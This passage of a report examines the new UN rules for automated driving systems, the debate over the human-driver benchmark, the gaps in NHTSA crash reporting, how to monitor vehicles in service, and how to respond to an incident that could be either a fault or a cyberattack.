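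| Credible testing | Combines simulation, track and road tests, and shows that its simulations are reliable | Whether simulated drivers include slow and mistaken ones |
| Safety case | Sets out claims, arguments and evidence | Which claims fail if the driver does nothing |
| Data recording | Stores safety data in a standard, retrievable format and protects it from tampering | Whether records show what the driver saw and did |
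| In-service reporting | Monitors vehicles, investigates events and reports them to authorities | Whether the company notices drivers adapting |

The adopted text of the UN regulation may differ from the draft in some details. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) records late amendments to the fallback requirements and data-recording specifications.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that regulators will audit the manufacturer's choice of test scenarios to see whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. For an assessor interested in human behaviour, this audit may matter more than the test results, because a manufacturer can get a perfect score without ever simulating a sleeping driver.

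Regulation No. 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of its 62 parties object. United Nations (2026) notified countries on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to do so. Blocking the regulation would take 13 objections, which seems unlikely after a unanimous vote. A UN official also gave AFP a date of January 2027, but UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave "roughly one month" after the vote. New UN regulations from the forum's March session are on a similar timetable, and GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29* (2026) lists 20 October 2026 as their expected date.

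The global technical regulation has no such waiting period. The June vote established it, but it binds manufacturers only in countries that write it into national law. China's representative said her country's rule builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Critics and the industry

The rules require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. In comments on the draft to the US regulator NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026) objected that this comparison means little without objective criteria. It also wanted independent assessment, because safety cases could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". This risk is greatest in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly intervenes after problems appear.

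The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and automated-vehicle developers, filed its comments on the same day as the consumer group, so it was not replying to them. It supported adoption but agreed that nobody can yet measure the human benchmark. For now, it preferred to rely on the absence of unreasonable risk, a standard that is more familiar in US law but no easier to measure.

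The two groups disagree more sharply about who should check a safety case. The alliance argues that NHTSA lacks the legal authority and the technical staff to approve vehicles in advance, and that waiting for approval would delay technology that improves safety. It would accept document reviews and audits, and wants manufacturers to be able to use internal reviewers from a separate part of the company. Internal review can work only if the reviewer can block a release. Boeing's internal review of MCAS did not change the design's reliance on a single sensor.

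The alliance also criticises a requirement that a car stay still after a collision until a "road safety agent" directs it, arguing that help may be slow to arrive. The objection has some merit for a minor scrape in a fast lane, but the Cruise crash is a strong reason to keep the requirement whenever a person might be under the car.

The official guidance may not settle the argument over the human-driver benchmark. Under proposed wording listed by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers should explain how they apply the comparison with a human driver, and no single approach is presumed better. Two companies could therefore choose different hypothetical drivers and both pass. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that the guidance was still a draft after the vote and that further restructuring was expected by September.

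GlobalAutoRegs lists at least two planned rounds of amendments to the UN rules, with final drafts due by January 2029. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs), which would address the kind of breakdown San Francisco suffered during its power cut. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the motoring federation FIA, called the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

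### What US crash reports leave out

The United States collects crash reports under a 2021 NHTSA order. NHTSA amended the order in April 2025 and worked in 2026 to renew its permission to collect the data. After considering 14 comments, it kept the amended rules unchanged in its May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). The rules require a report if the automation was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

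| Event | Level 2 | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a strike on a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within five days | Within five days |
| Vehicle towed away, none of the above | No report | Within five days |
| Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck something | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
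| Near miss without contact | No report | No report |

The amended order dropped the one-day deadline for some crashes and no longer requires duplicate reports of the same crash or monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. NHTSA estimates that these and other changes cut yearly paperwork from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

The 30-second window is meant to include crashes that happen during handovers or are caused by mode confusion. It may be slightly short, because drivers in the 2014 study by Merat and colleagues took longer than 30 seconds to steady their steering. NHTSA has invited research on the window as it prepares to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

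Consumer Reports wanted each report to state whether the car had requested a takeover, begun a safety stop or used remote help, and to include the miles driven with the automation on. NHTSA declined to add mileage or near misses. It describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies, and can ask for mileage during an investigation. That limit is reasonable for finding defects, but it leaves out much of what is needed to judge human backup. A driver who brakes just in time produces no report, so the database contains many cases in which the driver failed and few successes. Nobody can therefore use it to calculate how reliable drivers are.

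### Reading data from service

A manufacturer can collect the missing information from its own cars, but each measure is easy to misread.

| Data | What a change could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers per 1,000 km | How often the car needs help | A fall may mean that drivers have stopped intervening |
| Near misses, such as hard braking within ten seconds of a handover | Drivers who take over too late | The count depends on the chosen threshold |
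| Attention alerts that reach the second stage | Drivers who look away for longer | Drivers may learn to glance up just before it |
| Rejected messages and failed logins | Attempted attacks | A successful forgery produces no rejection |

The safety and security teams should see these figures together. The safety team might blame inattentive drivers for a cluster of late takeovers in one town if it doesn't know that the same cars rejected hundreds of messages that morning. The company also needs the number of takeover requests and kilometres driven, so that it doesn't mistake a rise in incidents due to higher sales for a rise in danger.

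Service data are especially useful after an update, because an update can make earlier evidence about people obsolete even if the software passes every technical test. Suppose the trials used cars that requested a takeover every 50 km, and an update then improves the cameras so that requests come only every 2,000 km. Owners now get far less practice at taking over and may trust the car more, so the trial results no longer apply to them.

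Each human trial should therefore come with a list of the conditions it depends on: the alert's sound and timing, the display, the speed limit, what the driver may do meanwhile, and how often the car made requests. UN Regulation No. 156 already requires manufacturers to assess whether an update affects safety, and they could use this list to decide when to repeat a trial. They can then check the result with a small release. If 2% of drivers normally respond late, 1,000 requests should produce about 20 late responses. Forty would be a good reason to withdraw the update, because the number would almost never double by chance.

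### When nobody knows whether it is a fault or an attack

In a hypothetical incident, 60 Level 3 cars in one city request takeovers within five minutes. Each request lists a road as closed when it is open. Nine drivers don't respond, and their cars stop in traffic. The cause could be a corrupted map file or an intruder with a stolen login.

If the safety team investigates an event as a fault while the security team investigates it as an intrusion, their actions can undermine each other. One team should handle the event, with engineers from both disciplines, someone who understands driver behaviour, and a leader with the authority to restrict the feature. The team's first actions should be safe whether the cause is a fault or an intrusion.

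| Possible action | If it is a fault | If it is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Block new activations and let current trips continue | Limits the number of cars affected | Limits the number of cars affected |
| Order all active cars to hand over at once | Creates thousands of unnecessary takeovers | Completes the attacker's work |
| Send out a quick software fix | May solve the problem | May use a channel that the attacker controls |
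| Restart the stopped cars | May clear the problem | May erase traces of the intrusion |

The first action is usually the best start, but the team needs a way to do it without using the suspect servers. If the current trips are becoming dangerous, the cars can slow down and hand over control in small groups. The nine stopped cars are the most urgent problem. Staff should warn the police and help the occupants move the cars, even if that destroys some evidence. They should copy the logs first if there is time.

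The engineers then look for facts that distinguish the two causes. A faulty map should affect every car with the same file, including cars in the company's workshop. A forged message should appear in the cars' records without a matching decision by an employee. Neither test is conclusive, because an intruder could have corrupted the map. The team should therefore not close the security investigation just because it has found a fault.

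Drivers need an instruction before the cause is known, and "Drive manually until further notice" is correct in either case. The company can't wait to establish the cause before reporting to authorities either. If one of the stopped cars has caused an injury in the United States, NHTSA's five-day reporting deadline starts when the company hears of the alleged crash, even if it hasn't verified the facts.

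The team can restore the feature once it has removed the cause or blocked both possible causes. It should correct the safety case first, then begin with a few cars. Nine of the 60 drivers (15%) did not respond, which is new evidence about how drivers behave even if the team never finds the attacker or the faulty file.
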